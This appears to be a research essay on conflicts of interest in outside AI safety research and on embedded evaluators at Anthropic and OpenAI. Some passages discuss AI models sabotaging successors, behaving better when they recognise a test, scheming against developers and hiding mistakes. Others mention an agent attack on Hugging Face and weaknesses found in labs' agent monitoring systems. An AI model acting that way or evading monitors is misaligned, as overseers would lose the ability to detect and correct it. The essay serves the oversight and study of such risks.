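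Money and time would also be problems for a new shared laboratory like CERN. CERN spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year, while Anthropic's deals for computing power were worth $500 billion by Nathan Calvin's count. CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, eight years after a physicist proposed a shared European laboratory. That is a very long time in AI, although a new laboratory could start sooner by renting computers and studying existing open-weight models.

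Politicians have mostly used the comparison with CERN for projects other than safety research. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, likened a €20 billion plan for huge computing centres to a CERN for AI. The centres are meant to help European companies and scientists build large models. The Commission has also started a pilot called RAISE, which brings together computing power, data and researchers for the use of AI in science. An international safety laboratory with its own frontier models remains a proposal, and it wouldn't give anyone access to AI companies' unreleased models.

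## Does company money bias outside researchers?

Company money can affect outside research without anyone being dishonest. Few researchers would knowingly change a result to please a funder, but funding can change which questions they ask, what answers they find and who stays in the field.

Someone could test whether company money changes the questions researchers ask by comparing the topics of funded and unfunded researchers, ideally by following the same people before and after their first grant. Testing whether it changes their answers would require many funded and unfunded studies of the same question. Its effect on who stays in the field is the hardest to show, because that means following careers for years, including those of people who ran out of grants and left.

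### Sponsored drug trials

The best evidence on whether funding changes researchers' answers comes from medicine, where companies have long paid for studies of their own products. Most clinical trial reports disclose who paid, and trials on the same subject are often similar enough to combine, as *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains.

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, published its latest analysis of the subject, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in 2017. The analysis combined 75 papers, each comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

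The main measure was a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a given feature divided by the share of other studies with it. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 60 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 76 of 100 sponsored studies did. The range after each ratio in the table is its 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

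| Feature of the study | Risk ratio, sponsored against other studies | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from poor blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

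The ratio for harms is too uncertain to mean much. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether treatments work and low on conclusions.

In the sponsored studies, random assignment of patients to treatments and follow-up were as good as in the others, and blinding (keeping people from knowing who got which treatment) was better. Cochrane therefore concluded that the bias came from something the standard quality checks don't measure.

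One possible source of bias is the choice of comparison. Suppose a company tests its new painkiller against a low dose of an old one. Even if the trial were otherwise flawless, the new drug would probably win, and doctors still wouldn't know whether it beats a proper dose. *Negative pressure wound therapy*, a study of unpublished results for one treatment, mentions unsuitable comparisons and limits on publication among the problems researchers have linked to sponsorship. A company can also run several sound trials and publish only the ones that went well.

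Another, more innocent explanation is that a company may drop its weaker drugs early and pay only for trials it expects to succeed. Nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random, so the risk ratios can't show how much of the difference comes from bias.

A more recent study, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023), found a similar pattern in 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

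But the effect does not appear everywhere. *The Influence of Industry Affiliation on Randomized Controlled Trials of Platelet-Rich Plasma* found no link between industry ties and conclusions in trials of an injection for arthritic knees. Most of those trials found that the injection did at least as well as the alternatives, so conclusions could not differ much between trials with industry ties and those without.

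AI evaluators face a similar problem. If a lab pays a team to test whether its safeguards stop people from getting help with a biological weapon, and the team spends an afternoon trying only simple requests, the safeguards will probably do well. The team could record every attempt accurately and still tell the public little about what a determined expert could do.

### The comparison with tobacco

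In 1954 American tobacco companies were losing customers because of reports that smoking caused lung cancer. They bought a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to cooperate with people who protected public health, and set up a body to fund independent scientists. By 1986 that body said it had spent over $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how tobacco companies funded university research. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often chose the projects, and refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They looked for other causes of lung cancer to study, such as keeping pet birds. Much of the science was good, and the companies later showed a jury a list of the universities they had supported.

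Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding could serve the same purposes, by improving the companies' image and steering researchers towards convenient questions. They don't claim that the companies intend this. The tobacco industry's motives became clear only after lawsuits forced it to release internal documents, and nothing similar has happened to technology companies. They also admit that they chose tobacco partly because it provokes a strong gut reaction. That reaction may make academics take conflicts of interest more seriously, as they hoped, but it isn't evidence about AI.

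The comparison with tobacco companies was mainly about research on AI ethics, and it fits AI safety grants less well. Tobacco companies steered money away from research on the danger of their product, while AI companies offer safety grants explicitly for research on dangerous models. AI companies can still avoid the most awkward questions, for instance by funding research on a model's technical faults but not on whether they should have released it.

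### Where the 84% comes from

People sometimes say that 84% of computer science professors take industry money, a much broader claim than the one in Abdalla and Abdalla's paper, which contains the same number and is very probably its source. *The tech industry controls CS conference funding*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, states the broader claim in the present tense, as a fact about professors in general.

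"The Grey Hoodie Project" looked up 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, mostly using the professors' own websites. Of the 148 whose history it could establish, 125, or 84%, had at some point had a financial tie to one of 14 technology companies. The ties included internships, consulting and scholarships during a doctorate, so one summer internship at IBM 20 years earlier would count.

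The other 119 professors had not published enough information to classify. If none of them had ties, the true share would be 47%, and if all of them did, it would be 91%. The method probably inflated the 84% figure, because one internship on a CV counted as a tie, while ruling out ties required a fairly complete record. Of the professors whose funding was known, 52% had received direct research funding or awards from industry, which is closer to what people usually mean by industry money. They made up 29% of all 267 professors.

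Of the 33 professors with a known history who had written at least one paper on AI ethics, 32 had some tie, but the count doesn't cover what the papers concluded. Mohamed Abdalla discloses an internship at Google, so he would count as tied by his own broad measure, yet he still compared Google to a tobacco company.

Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected in a comment on the Princeton CITP post that it showed no evidence of companies controlling research. He suggested that companies had hired so many professors that academics might be setting the companies' agenda instead. He also thought that academia, industry and government agreed on many technical questions, such as how to make models more reliable. But he wrote that when universities take company money to study how AI affects society and who gains power from it, they must make it absolutely clear that the company has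 no role in directing the details.

### Evidence from research on technology

Social media research offers better evidence on whether company money changes the questions researchers ask. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, taken money from or published with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

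About half the papers had such a tie. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. The companies would want roughly this pattern, since it directs attention to what users do wrong. But the data can't show whether money changed researchers' interests or went to people whose interests already suited the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave a comparison of findings within each topic to future research.

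*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) compares the standards that Meta's research applied to favorable and unfavorable findings. In one study of benefits to users' well-being, the researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as large by chance if there were no real effect. In a study of the 2020 US election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076. They treated the result as not significant, although it would have met the 0.1 threshold used in the well-being study.

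This correction is usually good practice, and nobody has shown that the researchers made it to protect Meta. But the example shows how much a reasonable choice of method can affect a conclusion.

The same 2025 paper describes how money can affect who stays in a field, which philosophers of science call industrial selection. Suppose ten researchers study whether chatbots make people dependent on them. Five run week-long experiments and rarely find harm, while the other five follow users for years and sometimes find it. A company funds the first five because their experiments give quick, clear results. They publish more, get better jobs and train more students, who learn to run week-long experiments. After a decade, most of the field uses a method that tends to miss slow harm, although nobody has changed their mind or hidden a result.

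Some data fit this story. In the social media study, the top tenth of authors had 79% of industry support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these leading journals almost always had industry ties. In AI research generally, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* found that 12% of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. But companies may prefer researchers who are already successful, and neither study followed the people who left.

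No known study compares the conclusions of company-funded and independent AI safety research, though one may exist. Such a study would be difficult. Someone would have to find many teams that had tested the same claim, such as that a certain kind of safeguard resists attack, and then judge each paper's conclusion without knowing who funded it. But safety researchers use different models and tests, and papers may not list free credits as funding.

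The ratios from medicine should therefore not be treated as measurements of AI safety research. They are most relevant when a lab pays for a test of its own model, because that most resembles a drug company paying for a trial of its own drug. They are less relevant to a grant for research on a topic such as the mathematics of cooperation between AI systems, where no particular answer would help the company sell anything.

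### Philosophers argue about disclosure

In July 2026 the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose conflicts of interest. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (2026), they write that philosophy has hardly any such disclosure because companies rarely used to fund philosophical work, though they now do. O'Connor told *Science* that there had been "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the last five years, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026).

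The letter covers more than grants. Its list, quoted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026), includes investments, unpaid consulting, free access to data or models, and close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies. About 170 people had signed when O'Connor and Callender explained their reasons. O'Connor also helped write both papers on social media and technology research, so one person contributed to both the campaign and some of the best evidence for it.

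Victor Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI, replied in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*. He supports disclosure, and agrees that a sound argument can mislead if its author gives strong objections only a few sentences. But he thinks the conflicts of interest, though real, are not significant, because the "vast majority of work in AI ethics is negative" about the technology. He argues that journals prefer papers that find problems with AI, and that academics have their own reasons to dislike it, such as students submitting essays written by chatbots. In his view, a few enthusiasts with industry funding make the literature less lopsided.

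Kumar says he has taken no money from AI companies and discloses that two other organisations supported his essay. He also worries about what disclosure might lead to, such as journals refusing papers from people with industry funding.

Callender answered that a small amount of biased research can do a lot of damage. Most of the research linking smoking to lung cancer had public or nonprofit funding, and a handful of scientists still had a huge effect on climate change denial because companies and politicians kept citing them. He said the letter asked only for transparency, although he thinks universities are right to cut ties in special cases such as tobacco.

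Callender has the stronger argument here. A company that wants to delay a law needs only a few respectable experts to testify, even if most academics disagree with them. In the social media study, papers with industry ties received about twice as much attention as others, including from policymakers, although the reason is unclear.

Kumar's point about other incentives still matters in AI safety, where many donors fear AI and may prefer researchers who share that fear. This preference could offset some of the companies' influence, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. If industry funding led some researchers to understate job losses and donors' fears led others to overstate the risk of extinction, the public would be misinformed about both.

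### Investments, old jobs and marriages

Some ties in AI safety are personal. Transformer reports that Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US government's AI centre, is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR, which grew out of his old nonprofit, has hired former Coefficient Giving staff. According to Transformer, most safety researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners in their own office or at a lab.

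The article *Who Funds the Watchdogs* makes more serious claims. It says that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving under its earlier name, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article found no evidence that his job had influenced any grant, but says that no mechanism exists to prevent this. An outsider can't easily confirm this last claim, because a funder may have internal rules about who must stay out of a decision.

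The article also discusses SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices and has consistently ranked Anthropic first. It says SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021 and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. It also says an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects including its rating method. The article reports no conflict-of-interest policy at SaferAI and includes no reply from SaferAI, Tallinn or Anthropic.

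These claims need checking against the organisations' own records, because the article contains at least one numerical error. It describes $37.8 billion as roughly seven times $336 million, but the actual ratio is more than a hundred to one.

If the claims about SaferAI are correct, its main donor would probably gain from the public thinking Anthropic was safe, but that doesn't prove he influenced the ratings. SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, which suggests it was willing to criticise the company. But a low score doesn't rule out bias, because customers may care more about which company ranks first than about the scores. A better check would be to have people with no ties to any of the companies score the same evidence with the company names removed.

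Outside researchers can also become dependent on donors who have no link to a lab. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. The drop alone doesn't show that a donor left, because nonprofits may record a grant for several years as revenue in the first, but it does suggest that Redwood relied on a few large gifts.

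The founder of another small organisation, Coordinal Research, described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He had a grievance, because Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, but a study of successful researchers would leave out people like him. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks funders also influence which questions researchers study. According to Transformer, he has called the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

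The financial ties may soon become much larger. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Anthropic's seven founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, although they named no recipients. If much of that went to safety research, many outside researchers would depend on money that came from Anthropic's success, even if the company had no say in the grants. They might hesitate to publish findings that could sharply lower Anthropic's share price.

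An evaluator that avoided every tie to AI companies would run worse tests, because it couldn't hire people who have worked at labs and know how companies train models and where problems tend to appear. It is more practical to keep people out of decisions about a former employer, a spouse's employer or a company whose shares they own.

### What disclosure can repair

Medical researchers already have detailed rules for disclosing conflicts of interest. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, asks for every author's conflicts, including shares and paid advice, and any steps taken to limit their influence. It stresses that a conflict implies a risk, not that anyone has done wrong. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a companion guide for planning trials, notes that companies also give indirect support, such as free drugs, equipment or statistical help.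 In AI safety, the equivalents would be credits for using a model and early access to it.

When researchers disclose company ties, readers know to look for confirmation from somebody else, and editors can choose reviewers without the same ties. Disclosure also makes studies like Cochrane's possible, because researchers must know which work was sponsored to compare it with independent work.

Disclosure works only if people do it. In 42% of the social media papers that declared no competing interests, authors had ties that Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought the journals' rules covered. Of the papers handled by academic editors, about a third had an editor with industry ties, and none of those ties appeared in the published articles. Disclosure rules that apply only to authors would miss the editors' ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that independent authors replace the usual statement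 of no competing interests with a specific one saying that they have had no funding from, employment with or collaboration with any company in the industry.

Broad rules can become a burden, though. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who signed the letter, doubted that anyone could work out who had paid for every conference trip over 20 years. Another commenter, J.P. Loo, proposed a public register that researchers would keep up to date and cite in each paper. In AI safety, a register would also help because so many people have some tie to a lab that readers would learn very little from a bare list. A useful entry would include the amount of money, when the funding ended and whether the company could block publication.

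Even full disclosure of funding would leave the three effects in place. It wouldn't get unfunded questions studied or bring back researchers who left, and readers who learn that a lab paid for a study still can't tell what the results would have been without its money. Abdalla and Abdalla therefore think that people who study technology's effects on society should be financially independent of the companies. There are milder options, such as the special review that the University of California requires before its researchers can take tobacco money.

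Outside research on closed models needs more than financial independence, because the company also controls access. After a sponsored drug trial, another team can often test the same drug. When a lab lets a team examine a model before release, that may be the only team with access, in which case readers who learn that the lab paid for the work have no independent result to compare it with.

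## Can outsiders do independent work inside a company?

Academics who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US presidential election similarly depended on permission from Meta, which owns both platforms. Only Meta had the data and could change what users saw. Before the election, it agreed to a joint project with Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who brought in 15 more academics. Meta covered the research costs, but the academics took no pay from the company.

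The partnership allowed experiments that no university could have run alone. In one, the team replaced the usual algorithmic feeds of thousands of consenting users with feeds that showed the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

The academics had some real protections. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance and had the final say over the text of their papers, which Meta could review only for privacy and legal problems. But they relied on Meta's employees, who controlled the raw data, to extract and process it. The first four papers came out in July 2023, nearly three years after the election.

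The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Writing in *Science* in 2023, he called the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but he did not think the project should be a model for future work with companies. He wrote that the academics had "independence by permission". Meta let them publish what they found. But outsiders can only ask for data they know exists, and Meta decided what the academics could look at and how much staff time their questions got.

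A company can also affect a result without editing the paper. In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had taken temporary emergency measures around the election, which reduced the misinformation in its usual feed. The experiment therefore compared the newest-first feed with an atypical version of the usual one. Its results may be right for those months but misleading about other times.

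### The September pledges

AI labs have recently made outsiders a more ambitious offer than Meta did. On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. He committed the company to "employee-like access", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

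Outsiders had tested models before, usually close to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model can do harm before release, while only the lab is using it, for instance by sabotaging its successor. The danger also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs, and nobody can learn that by questioning the model. Finally, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

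Apollo would get more work if labs accepted this argument, but the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's internal agents supports it. However, Apollo slightly overstates how late outside testing used to start. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4.

An embedded evaluator still needs something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a lab state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute them, then report publicly. Apollo borrows this approach from auditing in other industries. It also warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or staff, or if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions.

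Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies the method to scheming. It lists four claims a lab should be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, that strong tests have not brought out such behaviour, that the model never attempted it during internal use, and that people would detect the reasoning behind it. Outsiders can test the second claim with ordinary access to a model. To test the others, they need training data, records of internal use and details of the lab's monitoring.

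### What Anthropic has opened to METR

Anthropic put its pledge into practice first. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members have desks in Anthropic's offices, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

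METR's embedded team still cannot see customer data, legally protected communications or the models' architecture, meaning how their networks are put together. Anthropic worries about leaks because METR also works with its competitors. For the same reason, METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The restriction on architecture could matter for safety. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, the model would be harder to monitor, and METR would need to know about the change. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the issue is important enough.

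Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it set in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can object publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

METR had already done something similar from outside in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) assessed each of the report's five redactions, four of which Anthropic had made to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and it would have labelled the public safety redaction differently. It concluded that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. Readers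 have to trust METR on this, but that is better than having to trust Anthropic alone.

Other evaluators get less access than METR under a three-tier system that Anthropic is setting up. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights to the middle one but much wider access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that review.

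The terms seem to have improved during negotiations, since a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about the limits on access.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks, because a bank understands its own risks better than outsiders do. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority, so the bank cannot choose or dismiss them, and the authority can order the bank to change what it does.

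### OpenAI's agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the accord it had signed at the White House in September. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He considers all four organizations good choices and is glad the work is happening, but thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

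Apollo has published the most about its terms. Six of its researchers will work at OpenAI for four months, which comes to 24 person-months, or six for each of the four claims about scheming. They will write two reports, one on whether training encouraged subversion and the other on testing, internal use and whether anyone would detect subversion. Each report will list the questions Apollo could not answer.

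OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code, training data and records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. The records include the model's written reasoning where available. Apollo can also query the model's checkpoints. But its access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Apollo's researchers would apparently have to ask before following up a worrying sign in a model outside the agreement.

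Press accounts give different impressions of whether OpenAI can withhold unfavourable information. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. UA.News gives the same three reasons but adds that OpenAI agreed not to conceal data merely because it could be unfavourable. According to Apollo's own statement, quoted by thezvi, OpenAI may similarly ask for confidential information to be removed from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable".

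OpenAI can keep damaging evidence hidden, but only for a reason other than the damage. Suppose Apollo found that a training task had rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. Apollo could publish that conclusion, but OpenAI could have the details of the task removed as a trade secret. Apollo could then explain how the redaction affected readers' ability to judge the conclusion. A sceptical reader would still have to take Apollo's word for the conclusion itself.

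Under a separate rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been off for two weeks, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as a log showing the gap. If OpenAI declined to confirm, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing gossip as fact, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish some of the evidence against OpenAI.

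OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of an NPR report, describes a list of approved employees. It says assessors must involve management before a substantive talk with anyone else and cannot read staff messages on Slack. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that open conversations help evaluators learn what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

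Von Arx's objection is much like Wagner's about Meta. An assessor who doesn't know that a monitoring system failed won't ask to interview the engineer who repaired it.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than at Anthropic. OpenAI says METR will look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run and have access to checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring results. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR asked for in October, when it proposed that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems.

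Transluce has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance, according to Mother Jones. Goodfire's interpretability work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but its presence should not count as an independent check on them.

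The table compares these agreements with the Meta studies.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | What is open | Who can stop publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics at Meta, 2020 | Meta paid research costs; academics unpaid by Meta | Academics and Meta together | Data that Meta's staff prepared | Nobody, apart from privacy and legal limits |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Undisclosed; METR will describe it | Most internal systems, but not customer data or architecture | Nobody; Anthropic can require some redactions |
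| SecureBio at Anthropic | Undisclosed | One chapter of a risk report | Limited | Anthropic |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Still under discussion | More limited than for METR | Undisclosed; rights weaker than METR's |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Apollo and OpenAI agree the claims | Selected models, code, data and staff | Nobody can block the conclusions; OpenAI can limit the evidence |
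| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI picks the training run; METR sets priorities within it | Checkpoints and records from that run | Undisclosed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | What OpenAI approves in advance | Undisclosed |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Undisclosed | Apparently both companies | Model internals | Undisclosed |

### Money from the company under assessment

METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies and relies on individual donors, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That suits a small nonprofit, but donations may not pay for year-round teams at every lab. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model".

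Critics object to Accenture because it already has a joint business group with Anthropic, the kind of tie that the evaluators' open letter would rule out. The choice of Accenture is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own October statement, which says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess.

Financial auditors have had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, slightly more for consulting and other work than for the audit. After Enron collapsed, the United States banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but no such rule covers AI evaluators.

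There is a decent case for Accenture. It is so large that it could easily survive losing Anthropic as a client, whereas a small firm with a single customer might not. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that Accenture knows how businesses and governments use AI, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Few nonprofits could match that. But the Accenture managers who handle Anthropic's account still have reason to keep Anthropic happy.

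Anthropic seems to agree that it shouldn't be the one paying. It said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would bring their own money. Labs already pay into joint funds for safety research, so they could probably set up one for evaluators without waiting for a law, provided somebody else chose who got the money.

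### Six people in a large company

Six people cannot read everything that a lab with thousands of employees produces, and AI agents now produce much of it. For example, when two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had only two days on site at first, and later six. They had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

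Evaluators can learn a lot from a well-chosen sample without reading everything. But to choose it well, they need to know where to look, and they can only learn that if they have time and staff who talk to them. METR's open-ended access at Anthropic is more promising in this respect than Apollo's four months at OpenAI.

Anthropic says embedded evaluators do not reduce its responsibility for the safety of its models. This is right, since the team has only six people. Customers and politicians might mistake METR's presence in Anthropic's offices for a guarantee, which METR has not offered.

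### Can the company ask them to leave?

Nothing in the published terms stops Anthropic or OpenAI from ending these arrangements. Defenders can answer that a lab would get bad publicity for doing so, especially if it ended its arrangement with METR just before an unfavourable report. That is a real deterrent, and it will be stronger while politicians and journalists are watching.

OpenAI could end the arrangement more quietly, and with much less damage to itself, by not renewing with Apollo after four months or by choosing a less demanding evaluator. Meta again offers a precedent. Researchers had used its tool CrowdTangle for years to follow what was spreading on Facebook, and Meta shut it down in August 2024 despite their protests. Evaluators know that access can end this way, so those who hope to be invited back have some reason to be gentle in their criticism.

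### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them, which is why the three dismissals at OpenAI in October alarmed people who work on safety. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni, another, wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside evaluators. He worried that OpenAI would cut corners on safety if people stopped talking to the evaluators.

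Korbak and Balesni say the dismissals were due to their contact with evaluators, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. OpenAI said at the time that it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors", according to CNBC. It announced those contracts about a month later.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee who sends an evaluator an internal document might be helping with an investigation and breaking a confidentiality rule at the same time. Nobody has published enough about the messages for an outsider to judge whether the dismissals were fair. Fair or not, the dismissals have probably made other employees more cautious. Anthropic's instruction to share information with METR as with a colleague helps prevent this, because staff know they have permission. Some employees may also learn from OpenAI's approved list that they can speak,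 but everyone else could reasonably take it as a warning.

Korbak has since criticised the November agreements, saying they treat auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. He has an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but he also knows better than most people what investigators there needed.

### What evaluators have found so far

The six METR staff at Anthropic and the four assessors at OpenAI have not yet published findings from these new arrangements. Earlier, smaller projects have produced findings, some of them unflattering to the companies.

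In May 2026 METR reviewed the discussion of AI that automates AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, because the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Anthropic's own staff might have found this kind of criticism awkward to publish. Anthropic later gave METR more access.

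METR has also tested the systems that labs use to monitor their AI agents. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's monitoring and discovered several new vulnerabilities. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the researchers found several weaknesses in its monitoring. OpenAI told the researchers it had fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use, but they had not verified this.

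The conditions at OpenAI were strict. Somebody accompanied the researchers on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, though they said they expected more openness in future. Some secrecy makes sense because the full report might help an attacker, but it also means the public can't tell how serious the weaknesses were.

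Publication rights have improved over the year, at least at Anthropic. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, but METR needed the companies' approval to publish any non-public information. By October, METR could publish its findings at Anthropic without approval.

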